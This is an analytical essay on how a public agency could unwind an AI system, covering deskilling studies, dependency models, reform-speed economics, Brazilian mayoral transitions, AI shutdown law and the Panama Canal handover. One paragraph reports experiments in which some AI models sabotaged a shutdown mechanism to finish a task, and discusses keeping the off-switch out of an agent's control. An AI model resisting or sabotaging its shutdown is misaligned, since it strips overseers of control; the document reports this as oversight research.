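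The result is also less reassuring than it looks in the table. For experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a true fall from about 28 to 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors detected no more with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors benefited from the AI, but they were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

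Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after they began using it. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring, although three years of ordinary learning could again have masked some loss. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI and doctors' reasoning and concluded that the evidence does not establish how much AI harms that reasoning or how long the harm lasts.

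The doctors in all these studies kept performing colonoscopies, steering the camera, examining the images and making the decisions while the AI marked areas on the screen. Officials whose agency has automated whole decisions may get no practice at all, so the colonoscopy studies cannot show how much those officials would forget.

### Taking the help away without warning

Randomised experiments are not confounded by other changes happening at the same time, though they are much shorter. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked 354 people to solve 15 fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant preloaded with the answers for the first 12, then lost it without warning. They got 57 percent of the last three problems right, compared with 74 percent for people who had worked alone throughout.

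Part of that gap came from how the experiment excluded participants. The researchers removed anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. A second experiment, with 667 people, based exclusions on a test taken before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71 percent against 77 but was still statistically significant.

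How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who said they mainly asked it for answers later solved 65 percent, while those who said they asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had AI. The assistant's users chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect the sort of person who asks for answers. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) similarly reports that AI that guides people without giving answers can prevent a loss of skill, but that researchers have not yet shown that it leaves people more skilled than working without AI does.

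These sessions took only about a quarter of an hour, so they are probably better evidence of missed practice and lower persistence than of the decay of a skill built up over years. In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, people who had lost the AI also skipped more problems, though in the second the overall difference could have been chance. If an office suddenly lost its AI, staff who could do the work might similarly give up on difficult files.

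In a puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later averaged 3.42 correct answers a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so the help may not have caused the gap. But those who used the AI did worse alone than their speed with help suggested, while the others did better than their speed in the same phase suggested. An agency may therefore overestimate what its staff can do alone if it judges them by their output with the AI running. It has to test them without the AI, on tasks that resemble their real work.

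### A model of how people become dependent

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a mathematical model to ask when delegation would lead to a collapse in human ability. The model follows two quantities, each between 0 and 1. H is human capability, where 1 means full competence, and D is the share of tasks people hand to the AI. Capability changes over time as follows:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

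The first part describes learning. People learn at a rate α, but only on the tasks they still do themselves, which is why 1 − D appears. They learn slowly when they know almost nothing and when they have almost mastered the job. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning. The second part describes forgetting, which happens at a rate β and gets faster as people delegate more.

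Delegation has its own equation:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability compared with a human expert's. When K is greater than H, people hand over more work, and γ sets how strongly they respond. They also copy their colleagues' average delegation, D̄, and δ sets how strongly they do so. The factors D and 1 − D keep D, the share of work delegated, between 0 and 1.

The equations form a loop. A better AI leads people to delegate, so they practise less and their skills fade. This increases the AI's advantage, so they delegate more. While K is below 1, people can end up either fully capable and doing everything themselves, or incapable and delegating everything, depending on where they start. When K reaches 1, only the second outcome is stable.

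Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people with random variation. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 when K was 0.85 and to 0.16 when K was 0.90. The steepest fall came at about 0.85, which they call the critical threshold, K*. K* ranged from roughly 0.82 to 0.92 when they changed the other settings, and it was lower when the AI covered a wider range of tasks. A calculator, for example, is extremely good at arithmetic but does not cause a collapse, because it does nothing else.

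GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in 2023 on the paper's measure, which averages four professional benchmarks. If the threshold is real, any office that uses today's AI for most of its work is probably past it.

In the model, people lose more capability when the AI is more reliable, because breakdowns force them to practise. With K at 0.90, average capability was 0.13 with an AI that never failed and 0.35 with one that was unavailable a quarter of the time. Planned work without the AI has a similar effect, without making a service such as pensions unreliable. Requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks unaided nearly doubled capability, from 0.16 to 0.31, but that is still less than a third of full competence.

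Park and colleagues acknowledge that current data support the rates of skill decay but not the threshold, K*, which follows from the form of the equations. They call K* a hypothesis until long-term studies test it. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet use as a proxy for delegation. The fit was close, but they accept that it does not establish cause. Internet use is also a poor proxy for handing a job to an AI.

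Even the decay rates are doubtful. The rate for medicine, about 2 percent a week, comes entirely from the Polish colonoscopy study, so the doubts about that study apply to the rate too. For pilots, Park and colleagues treated the 38 percent who failed certain tasks in a simulator as a 38 percent loss of ability, which gave a rate of 0.2 percent a month. These estimates are too far apart and too uncertain for an agency to sensibly use one to predict how quickly its own officials will forget how to assess a claim.

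### When rebuilding is no longer practical

The model's most alarming claim is that a collapse would be almost irreversible. Park and colleagues write that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Their own figures do not agree on this. One passage gives about 2,000 units of time for capability to climb from zero to half, and another gives recovery times of 28 to 78. The first equation can settle the matter. If people stop delegating altogether, D is 0, and the time needed to rise from nothing to a capability of H is:

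t = ln[(H + ε) / (ε(1 − H))] / [α(1 + ε)]

With the baseline values of 0.05 for α and 0.01 for ε, people take about 92 units of time to reach half of full capability. That is slow, but far less than the 2,000 given by 1/(αε), which ignores that learning speeds up as people improve. In the model, continuing to delegate everything traps people permanently, and an unwinding would end that delegation.

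*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a reversibility threshold, a level of human capacity below which an institution can no longer rebuild by normal means, because rebuilding would cost so much, for so long, that using the AI would always look like the better investment. This differs from K*, which is a level of AI ability at which human skills collapse.

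With the symbols changed to avoid confusion with those above, Sahoo's equation for capacity C from one year to the next is:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ(1 − eDₜ − aUₜ)

D is again the share of decisions delegated, and U is 1 if the remaining capacity went unused that year and 0 if it was used. The baseline sets e at 8 percent and a at 9 percent. An institution that delegated everything and practised nothing would lose 17 percent of its remaining capacity every year, and half of what it started with in under four years. Sahoo estimates that institutions would cross the threshold after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years with other plausible rates.

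These dates deserve little weight. The equation has no term for learning, so capacity can never rise, and the irreversibility is an assumption rather than a finding. Some of the calibration is also doubtful. To support a loss of 10 to 20 percent of complex skills per month, Sahoo cites a paper titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". Sienicki and Sienicki's general point that evidence for one step towards a permanent loss of control does not establish the whole path also applies here.

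The economic idea behind the threshold is still useful. An agency might keep postponing retraining because it would take years and cost far more than renewing its software contract. A government committed to unwinding has at least accepted that expense, and it can hire people from other agencies or bring back retired officials, which a whole society that had lost the skill could not do. For a single agency, the warning signs would be that nobody left can teach the work, the records no longer explain past decisions, and no budget would cover several years of training.

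Repeated audits could help show whether skills collapse suddenly. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) predicts that unaided performance holds up for a long time, then drops sharply past a threshold. It proposes comparing similar groups that work with and without AI by periodically testing both unaided. A steady decline would refute the theory. Agencies that gave their staff the same unaided test every year would gradually collect this kind of evidence.

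### An invented benefits agency

A hypothetical agency, with invented figures, can illustrate what an audit might find. It pays unemployment, disability and family benefits, and its AI settles 10,000 claims every working day.

The agency's contingency plan looks adequate. If the AI stopped, 300 named officials would each decide 12 claims a day by hand. Together they would decide 3,600 a day, more than a third of the normal number.

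The auditors find that 180 of the 300 have left or moved to other work, and another 70 joined after the AI arrived and have only ever approved its proposals. The remaining 50 are appeals officers, who still decide cases from the documents. But the figure of 12 a day comes from work in which the AI summarises each file. In a trial without summaries, each officer settles eight ordinary claims a day. Without the AI, the institution could therefore settle 400 claims a day, or 4 percent of the normal number, and only by halting appeals.

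The auditors then map the agency's six functions. For each one, they estimate how many working days it could continue before the harm passes a limit the agency set in advance.

| Function | What it needs from the others | What remains without the AI | How long it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Nothing | The online form still works, but nobody sorts the claims | 3 days, by which time urgent cases are buried among 30,000 forms |
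| Identity checks | The claim from intake | Counter staff can check 1,000 people a day | Indefinitely, as long as officials decide no more than 1,000 claims a day |
| Decisions | A sorted claim, a confirmed identity and a fraud check | The 50 appeals officers can settle 400 claims a day | 5 days, by which time 48,000 claims are waiting |
| Payments | New decisions, confirmed bank details and a fraud check | Ordinary software can repeat the previous month's payments | About 20 days, after which too many people's circumstances have changed |
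| Fraud detection | Claims, identity results and payment records | Nothing, since the agency deleted its old rules | Less than a day, unless the agency holds back new payments |
| Appeals | The original decision and the reasons for it | Officers can reassess a case from the documents, but the AI stored only scores | Several months, or no time at all if the officers move to decisions |

The map shows problems that a separate plan for each function would miss. It assigns the appeals officers two jobs, and they cannot do both. Identity checks would run at a tenth of the usual volume, but they would not delay claims until the agency could decide more than 1,000 a day. Losing fraud detection would force the agency, on the first day, either to pay new claims unchecked or to stop paying them. An official reading one file might spot a forged letter but would be unlikely to notice that 200 applicants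 had given the same bank account.

On Shelby's scale, fraud detection is in Tier 1. Decisions would be in Tier 2 for an outage of a day or two, but they belong in Tier 1 if the AI is leaving for good, because 400 claims a day is far too few. The effects would also be very uneven. People already receiving benefits would be paid as usual for about a month, while someone who had just lost a job could be without money from the first week.

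## Choosing how fast to go

An institution that knows what it can do without its AI still has to decide how quickly to give the work back to people. The invented benefits agency can't switch its AI off tomorrow, but waiting also causes problems. The AI keeps making whatever mistakes prompted its removal, the agency pays for two operations at once, and the people who are leaving may stop caring how well the work is done.

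Economists argued over a similar choice in the 1990s, when Eastern European countries were replacing central planning with markets. Advocates of a "big bang" wanted governments to carry out extensive reforms almost immediately. Gradualists wanted them to take smaller steps and learn from each.

### The value of being able to turn back

*The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) models a government that must choose the speed and order of large reforms without knowing how they will turn out. In the simplest version, the government has two reforms and can either introduce both at once or introduce the first, observe the result, and then add the second or reverse the first.

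The case for reforming step by step is that the first reform provides information about the whole package. If the results are bad, the government has only one reform to undo. Economists call this benefit option value, meaning the value of being able to decide later with better information. It depends on the reversal cost, which is what the government would pay to undo a failed reform. If undoing everything cost nothing, the government could try all the reforms at once and see whether they worked, as Merlevede and Schoors explain in *On the speed of economic reform* (2005).

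The case for a big bang is strongest when the reforms are complementary, meaning that each works properly only alongside the others. Freeing prices, for example, does little good while the managers of state firms have no reason to respond to them. A half-reformed economy may then do worse than an unreformed one, and phasing in the reforms keeps it in that state for longer.

Grigoriadis, in *Transition*, a set of lecture slides, writes the model out in symbols. In simpler notation, the advantage of going step by step is:

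G − B = δq(−r − V) − (1 − δ)(B − H)

G is the value of the gradual path and B the value of the big bang. H is the payoff while only the first reform is in place, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the government gives to everything after that stage. q is the chance that news from the first stage is bad enough for the government to turn back. r is the loss from turning back, and V is the payoff the government could expect if it continued anyway.

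The first term is the option value. Suppose pressing on would lose 50, so that V is −50, while undoing the first reform would lose 5. Turning back then saves 45, and the option value is that saving multiplied by the chance of needing to turn back and by the weight the government gives the future. The second term is the loss from waiting, because the government gets H during the first stage when it could have had B. Complementarity makes H negative, which increases that loss. Going step by step is better only if the first term is larger than the second.

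Staging therefore helps only if the government can learn something from it about the package as a whole. Grigoriadis shows that if the government already knows how many people the reforms will help, and is unsure only who they will be, a worthwhile big bang is always at least as good as going step by step.

Functions in an AI-managed institution can be complementary too. If the benefits agency gave decisions back to officials but left intake to an AI that sorted claims in a form only software could use, claims might take longer than if either officials or AI handled both steps. The agency could avoid this by moving all its functions together for a tenth of its claimants. Complementarity is therefore a strong argument against splitting up the chain of work, but a much weaker one against moving gradually.

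Merlevede and Schoors tried to quantify the trade-off using 25 former communist countries, 12 of which had reversed some of their reforms. They estimated how reform affected economic growth, then simulated a big bang lasting four years and a gradual path lasting nine. Without a reversal, output under the big bang overtook that under the gradual path after about four years. With an early reversal, output under the big bang never caught up within the simulated period. If a government cared about total output during the transition, gradualism became the better choice once the chance of reversal reached 22 to 31 percent. If it cared only about output at the end, the threshold was 41 to 52 percent.

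These thresholds are less reliable than they look. Merlevede and Schoors assumed that a reversal would send both kinds of reformer back to the same low level, which guaranteed that the faster one would fall further. Their estimate of the immediate cost of reform is also imprecise. The simulation illustrates the logic well, but its figure of 22 percent is not a reliable guide for a pension office.

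### An illustration with numbers

A rule much simpler than Dewatripont and Roland's model can illustrate which facts matter most to an agency. Its numbers are invented.

Let p be the chance that the human-run service works. Let C be the combined loss and reversal cost if the agency moves everything and the service fails. The agency can move everything at once, or first move a share of the work, s, as a trial. The trial reveals whether the full service would work, but the delay costs D. The expected losses are:

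Moving at once: (1 − p)C

Staging: D + (1 − p)sC

If the service fails during the trial, the agency loses only the share it has moved. Staging is therefore better when:

(1 − p)(1 − s)C > D

Suppose the human-run service has a 70 percent chance of working, the trial covers a tenth of the work, and a full failure would cost £100 million. Moving at once has an expected loss of £30 million, while staging has an expected loss of £3 million plus the cost of delay. The agency should run the trial if the delay would cost less than £27 million.

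A more confident agency can justify less delay. If p were 0.95, the threshold would fall to 4.5. Abrupt transfers can succeed when the incoming operator is capable enough, as when Egypt's operator took over the Suez Canal in 1956 and kept ships moving.

A dangerous AI increases D, which limits how long a trial can run but does not necessarily rule one out. Suppose the AI's mistakes do harm worth 5 a month across the whole caseload. During a six-month trial it would still handle 90 percent of the cases, so the delay would do harm worth 5 × 6 × 0.9, or 27, which is the threshold. If the harm were 10 a month, the trial could last no more than three months, and at 60 a month it could last about two weeks.

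The danger may also increase C, since an AI that an attacker has tampered with cannot serve as a backup, and claimants would be left with nothing if the human service failed. The rule then gives a higher threshold for delay just as delay becomes more harmful. Because both choices are bad, an agency in that position should look for a third, such as a temporary replacement run on simple rules.

An uninformative trial is worth much less. If the human service is going to fail but the trial has only a one-in-three chance of exposing the problem, the threshold falls from 27 to 9. A trial that could never expose it would have only downsides. An agency can easily run a trial that teaches it little. The benefits agency might give its trial to the 50 appeals officers, who still know how to decide a claim, and learn nothing about the hundreds of recruits it would need later. It might also leave the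 AI's help in place during the trial, as American air support continued while Afghan forces were taking over their country's security.

The rule's weakest assumption is that p stays the same while the agency waits. If a year of training raised p from 0.7 to 0.9, the expected loss from moving everything at once would fall from 30 to 10, so the year would be worth up to 20 even without a trial. But waiting could also hurt. If experienced people left during the year and p fell to 0.5, the expected loss would rise to 50.

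No agency will know these quantities precisely, and an average doesn't show who bears the loss. A month without income can be disastrous for a family even if the agency's total stays below the threshold. The calculation is still useful for finding which estimate would change the decision and is therefore worth spending time to improve.

### Keeping a staged handover going

A plan with several stages also gives its opponents several chances to stop it. Roland explains in *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* that both sides of the Eastern European debate wanted to make reform hard to undo. Advocates of a big bang hoped to use a brief political opportunity to make changes that would bind the next government. Gradualists hoped that each stage would create supporters for the next.

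Dewatripont and Roland thought gradual reforms might be easier to start. They also argued that people might be more willing to invest in a gradual reform, whereas under a big bang they might hold back to see whether it lasted. In the 1993 version of their paper, they add that this investment could make the reform harder to reverse. An official deciding whether to spend two years learning to assess disability claims is making a similar investment, and would reasonably want to know that the agency won't switch the AI back on after one year.

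Success in the early stages of a reform does not guarantee support for the later ones. A chapter of Willems's *Essays on optimal experimentation* (2012), written with Sweder van Wijnbergen, offers an explanation. Suppose everyone knows that a reform will benefit 68 people out of 100 and harm the other 32 by the same amount, but nobody knows who will gain. If the first 40 people to go through the reform all gain, only 28 of the remaining 60 can, so each of them has a 47 percent chance of gaining. Those 60 people, who are a majority, would vote to stop.

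Willems uses this idea to explain cases such as Slovakia, where voters removed a reforming government in 2006 although the economy was growing by 6.3 percent and unemployment had almost halved in four years. Voters may have had other reasons, and people rarely know in advance what share of them will lose. But an agency that hands over its easiest claims first could have the same problem, since people with complicated claims might suspect that the difficulties are still to come. Willems suggests that reforming one region after another, as China did, can sometimes avoid this. A region with an ordinary mix of claims would at least be a better guide to how the handover will go elsewhere.

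Elections also distort the choice of speed. In Merlevede and Schoors's simulations, the big bang took about four years to outperform gradual reform, so a politician with an election before then would prefer to go slowly even if there were no risk of reversal. A minister unwinding an AI system might likewise choose many small stages to keep delays out of the news until after a vote, and the plan would look cautious whether or not anyone learned from the stages.

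### What defeated mayors do

The best evidence against long transitions comes from Brazil, where municipalities vote in October and the winner takes office in January. Toral used the same close-election method as Akhtari and colleagues, but studied the period before the new mayor took office.

After a mayor's defeat, dismissals of temporary staff rose by 42 percent, hiring of permanent civil servants rose by 30 percent, and more officials resigned. Home visits, prenatal check-ups, consultations with young children, and vaccinations of infants and pregnant women all fell by 8 to 39 percent in the mayor's last three months, according to Toral's summary of the study, *Lame-duck governments disrupt the bureaucracy and service delivery before leaving office*.

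Interviews and comparisons between towns suggest why. Defeated mayors feared prosecution, so they dismissed temporary workers to comply better with hiring rules. Some hired permanent staff to leave their successor less money for new appointments. Mayors and senior officials also had less reason to supervise a service they were about to leave, and less authority over the people providing it. Problems with transport and other resources made things worse.

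Arruda and Rocha (2024), in *Political Turnover and Fatal Government Transitions*, traced the effects of similar disruptions on babies' health. Using monthly records and close elections, they found that prenatal consultations began to fall immediately after the mayor's defeat and were down by 10.3 percent of the average by December. Consultations recovered within a few months, but some pregnancies had already passed the stage at which care mattered most. The share of pregnancies with enough consultations fell by 5 percentage points, and the share with tests for syphilis and HIV fell by 4.

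Infant mortality rose by 0.96 deaths per 1,000 live births, or 6.7 percent of the average, among babies whose second trimester in the womb coincided with the transition. Almost all of the increase appears to come from causes that health care could have prevented. For comparison, Arruda and Rocha cite earlier research in which a major expansion of access to health care in Brazil reduced infant deaths by 1.72 per 1,000 after two years. The additional deaths after the transition occurred during the new administration's first two years, so anyone who judged the handover by its monthly figures would have seen consultations recover and missed the worst of the harm.

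The studies differ on which staff left. Toral found a jump in dismissals of temporary workers across the municipal workforce. Arruda and Rocha found 9 percent more dismissals of health staff on civil-service contracts in the election month, especially of those without tenure, but no rise in resignations. Some of the difference may be because Arruda and Rocha looked only at health staff and measured dismissals by month.

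Toral concludes that a shorter gap between the election and the inauguration could help. That is plausible, but the study did not test it, because it compared towns where the incumbent lost with towns where the incumbent won, and the gap was roughly the same in all of them. A shorter gap would limit the damage if services decline a little more every week. But an outgoing mayor can dismiss a doctor in an afternoon, so some damage could happen even with a short gap, and a winner with less time to prepare may make more mistakes in January.

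Arruda and Rocha propose regulating the transition instead. Brazilian municipalities must keep staff costs below 60 percent of revenue, and those closer to the limit dismissed more health staff after their mayor lost. Doctors were an obvious target because they are expensive. Changing a rule that encourages dismissals at such a bad time might do more good than holding the inauguration a few weeks earlier.

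### Could an outgoing AI operator behave like a defeated mayor?

Nobody has studied this behaviour in the removal of an AI system, so any comparison is an analogy. The analogy applies mainly to the company that supplies the AI and the staff who look after it.

The decline in supervision seems most likely to carry over. A supplier that knows it has lost a contract may move its best engineers to its remaining customers. The agency's managers may stop checking the AI for errors because the system will soon be gone. The software won't become demoralised, but its performance may still slip if nobody updates it when the benefit rules change.

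A supplier might also make the handover harder for its successor. It could sign the agency up to a long renewal before the agency decides to leave, or store case histories in a form that only its own products can read. Either would be the equivalent of filling the payroll with permanent staff. A company that expected a lawsuit over wrongful refusals might also try to avoid blame by setting its system to refer every doubtful claim to officials, who would then have too many cases before they were ready.

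Staff who expect to lose their jobs have good reason to leave early. In an unwinding, these could be the people who monitor the AI and understand its faults. The agency needs them until the last day, and could offer them a bonus for staying or a job in the new service. The Brazilian motive of making room for political supporters has no obvious counterpart here, although a minister could use an unwinding to hand out jobs.

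An advanced AI agent might interfere with its removal. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how the law halts dangerous technology, describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a task. The worst model did so in up to 97 percent of runs. The situations were artificial, and the models may have suspected a test. In more realistic scenarios the comparable rate was about 16 percent, among the lowest for the kinds of misbehaviour studied. This risk does not apply to a program of preset rules like the one at INSS, but a long notice period would give a capable agent more opportunities to interfere. The agency should place the means of switching off such an agent outside the agent's control.

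For these reasons, the outgoing operator should know it is leaving for as short a time as the work allows. But the Brazilian transitions lasted only about 65 days, and it could take years to train enough officials for a large benefits agency. The agency can ease this conflict by training officials first and giving the supplier formal notice late. The plan will rarely stay secret, so the contract should require the supplier to maintain its staff, error checks and updates until the final day, and should make part of the payment due only then.

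### When there is no choice of speed

Sometimes an institution loses its AI before anyone has chosen how fast to phase it out. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Perez, access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days before the order, so few institutions can have come to depend on it. A similar order against a model an agency had used for years would be far more disruptive.

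Public authorities have few clear legal powers to stop an AI that is already running. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop in seven. Only three of the seven, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system in operation. Most of the others apply to a service or its use, for example by suspending a public chatbot.

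The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar that halts them "in a safe state", but does not define a safe state. An organisation using such a system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, but no public authority can press the button. South Korea allows the head of any central government agency to request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, since the power is spread across central government and no institution has been set up to use it. Vietnam's law has the most complete division of responsibilities, with duties for developers and providers and a separate power for state agencies.

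Clear authority to stop an AI system can matter as much as the technical ability to do so. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 percent, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, cases of economic and social harm usually lacked the legal or institutional authority to order it, while cases of physical harm usually lacked the technical ability. These classifications depend on the models' assessments of what could have happened, and the incidents are not a random sample of AI use. Still, a benefits agency mostly causes economic harm, so it should decide in advance who can order a stop.

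The law does even less to keep a service running afterwards. None of the 40 instruments sets the order in which to shut a system down, or specifies who may authorise a restart and on what evidence. China's 2026 rules on humanlike chatbots require providers to tell users before a service ends and to keep records after some emergency stops, but neither duty keeps the service running. A Californian bill would have made developers consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

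Perez illustrates the danger with a scenario in which an AI agent diverts electricity from desalination plants. Stopping the agent does not restart the plants. They take several days to return to capacity, and in the meantime people have no other source of drinking water.

Older industries have more experience of stopping safely. A chemical plant holds heat and pressure, so cutting the power can cause the accident its operators want to prevent. They instead shut it down in a prepared sequence, and American law provides for even court-ordered stops to happen "in a safe and orderly manner". Perez proposes that everyone needed to stop an AI system should agree on an interruption plan before it goes into use. Emergency orders would name the activity to stop, limit disruption to other users, expire soon unless renewed, and state the conditions for starting again.

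For the benefits agency, such a plan would first block the AI's new decisions and hold any refusals or payments it had already queued, because stopping the AI does not cancel instructions it has already sent. The ordinary payment software could repeat last month's payments for about 20 days. Appeals officers would take the most urgent new claims, and the agency might pay other new applicants a small provisional sum and check their claims later. The agency would lose some money to fraud and would have to weigh that loss against leaving people with nothing.

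An emergency determines when an agency must stop using the AI, but not how quickly people must permanently take over all its work. If the agency can find a safe temporary replacement for the AI, it can still train staff and return the work to them in stages.

### Matching the speed to the conditions

These conditions will often conflict. Ongoing serious harm should usually outweigh the others in the decision to stop the AI, while the pace of returning the work should depend on the staff's ability to do it. The table combines the models, the Brazilian evidence and the analogy with AI suppliers. Nobody has tested it on an actual unwinding.

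| Condition | Favours an immediate stop | Favours a short transition | Favours a long transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from keeping the AI | Serious and continuing, or an attacker controls the system | Moderate, and checks can contain it for some months | Slight, with errors that officials can correct |
| Ability of the staff | They can run the service now, or a fallback will last until they can | They know the work but need practice | The agency must recruit and train most of them |
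| Cost of a failed handover | Low, or lower than the harm from waiting | Moderate, with the AI available as a backstop | High and hard to reverse |
| What a trial could reveal | Nothing useful in the time available | Most problems, within weeks | Important problems that appear only over a full year or in rare cases |
| Links between functions | A partly moved service would be dangerous | A partly moved service works badly, so the stages must be few and quick | Regions or groups of claimants can move separately |
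| Conduct of the outgoing operator | It is obstructing the handover or has already left | It is losing staff or interest | It has strong reasons to maintain the service until the end |

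## Building human capacity before the transfer

Most agencies that unwind an AI system will have to train people before handing them much of the work. Two canal handovers show how much that preparation can vary. Panama had twenty years to get ready to run its canal. Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956 and lost most of the canal's pilots seven weeks later, but ships kept moving through it, as they did through Panama's.

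### Twenty years in Panama

Under a treaty signed in 1977, a new American agency, the Panama Canal Commission, would run the Panama Canal from October 1979 and hand it to Panama on 31 December 1999. GAO's *Implementing The Panama Canal Treaty Of 1977* (1980), an audit for the US Congress, describes how the two countries shared management until then. Five Americans and four Panamanians sat on the commission's board. The administrator would be American and the deputy Panamanian until 1990, when a Panamanian would become administrator and an American deputy. Panamanians also had preference in hiring, though the auditors wondered whether this would increase the number of Panamanian employees.

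In 1986 only 1,281 of the Panama Canal Commission's 7,600 employees were American, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Canal Transfer Stirring Controversy in Panama*. But just 31 of the 230 pilots were Panamanian, up from four in 1979. A pilot takes control of each ship through the canal and its narrow locks, so the canal could not operate without pilots.

The table shows how slowly the pilots caught up with everyone else. The later figures come from the Panama Canal Commission's *Annual Report* (1992), Hughes's *Panama and the Canal* (1996), and *Canal improves safety record* (2000) by the Panama Canal Authority, the Panamanian agency that took over.

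| Year | Panamanian pilots | Share of all pilots | Panamanian share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 4 | – | – |
| 1986 | 31 | 13% | About 83% |
| 1992 | 100 | 43% | 88% |
| 1996 | – | 57% | Over 90% |
| 2000 | 264 | 91% | – |

At least 164 of the 264 Panamanian pilots in 2000 had joined since 1992, so most of the preparation for the hardest job to fill happened in the last third of the transition. In 1986 the commission's personnel director expected Panamanians to make up 90 to 95 percent of pilots by 1997, but in 1996 their share was still well below that.

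The delay began with recruitment. According to *Pilots Training Program in the Panama Canal* (Moreno Constantino, 2022), the canal had traditionally hired retired naval officers and ships' captains, and too few Panamanians had that background. The canal needed about 200 Panamanian pilots in 20 years, so it began training young ships' officers, but the first class did not start until July 1983 and had only nine members. They spent 20 months as understudies before they could begin formal pilot training. Today the understudy stage lasts three years and the formal training another 34 weeks.

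Canal pilots spend much of their training watching an experienced pilot and then doing the job beside one. An understudy accompanies a senior pilot on every assignment for weeks at a time. Under the older system, a new pilot went along on at least 66 trips, then spent a year on probation, starting with ships no longer than 385 feet and working up to 525. Moreno Constantino, a canal pilot, concludes that good training can make up for some missing experience, but nothing replaces what a senior pilot passes on to a junior one. Relying on senior pilots also limits the pace of training, because a canal with few to spare can't teach many juniors at once.

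Panamanian politicians complained that the Americans were training people too slowly. Panama caused some of the delay itself. Fernando Manfredo, the Panamanian deputy administrator, told the National Assembly in 1986 that no law yet defined the job of the future Panamanian administrator, and that employees wanted to know what would happen to them. In 1997, Panama passed the law setting up the new operator, and employees received their job offers only six months before the transfer.

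### The crisis of 1989

The plan for the top job was tested hardest when the two governments stopped cooperating. Panama's military ruler, Manuel Noriega, was in open conflict with the United States, and his regime was intimidating canal staff. His government nominated one of his friends as administrator, but President Bush's administration vetoed the choice and announced that Manfredo would fill the post temporarily. American troops invaded on 20 December 1989. The canal closed for several hours, the Los Angeles Times' *Combat in Panama* reported, but the appointment went ahead.

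Manfredo became acting administrator on 1 January 1990, as the timetable required. He had been deputy for ten years, so he could take over at short notice even though the governments had failed to agree on a permanent appointment. Gilberto Guardia took the post permanently in September. The Panama Canal Commission's *Annual Report* (1990) found no sign that the crisis had significantly affected traffic. Ocean-going ships made 12,052 transits that fiscal year, compared with 12,075 the year before. The commission temporarily charged shipowners 20 percent more for tugs and line handling to recover the costs of the crisis.

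Relations took years to recover. James McCarville, a consultant who worked on a transition plan in 1993, recalls in *Strategic Planning for the Transfer of the Panama Canal* that persuading the two sides to speak to each other was harder than any of the technical work. Many canal executives boasted that they would retire before the "big disaster". The US Congress later reduced the risk of disruption at the handover by letting Alberto Alemán Zubieta head the outgoing American agency and the incoming Panamanian one at the same time, according to his Senate testimony (*Testimony of Alberto Aleman Zubieta*, 1999).

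### The railway that went first

The railway beside the canal had no such apprenticeship. Panama received it near the start of the transition, and in 1980 GAO judged that the transfer of rail activities had gone smoothly. By 1989 the railway was in disrepair. In *A Man, a Plan, a Canal Railway*, Vantuono reports that Mike Haverty, an American railway executive who inspected it in 1994, remembers it as so bad that US regulators would have shut it down. Haverty's company later won the concession to rebuild the railway, so his account isn't neutral, but others agree that the line had decayed.

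Poor preparation was only one cause of the railway's decline. According to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Traffic Handled by the Panama Canal Railway, 2001-2014*, the railway had been losing traffic since a highway opened in 1943, and Panama then gave it little maintenance until the mid-1990s. Tolls could cover the canal's upkeep, but the railway lost money. It reopened in 2001 under private operators. GAO had seen only the first few months after the transfer, when trains can run well even on unmaintained track. A benefits agency could make the same mistake if it declared success after officials paid the first month's claims but had no budget to train the next group of officials.

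### After the transfer

The canal did not become less safe after 1999. In the first nine months under Panamanian control it had 16 accidents in 9,762 transits, compared with 19 in 9,471 during the same months of 1999, a difference that could easily be chance. The improvement is clearer by fiscal 2004, when there were 10 accidents, down from 28 in fiscal 1999, even though the tonnage of ships using the canal had risen by 17 percent, according to Marine Link's *Panama Canal Celebrates 5 Years* (2004).

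These are the operator's own figures, and they do not prove that the new managers were better than the old ones. The canal was also getting a wider channel, new locomotives to pull ships through the locks and better navigation equipment. The Panama Canal Authority's *Waterway Safer Than Ever in Its 90-Year History* credits both the staff and the modernisation.

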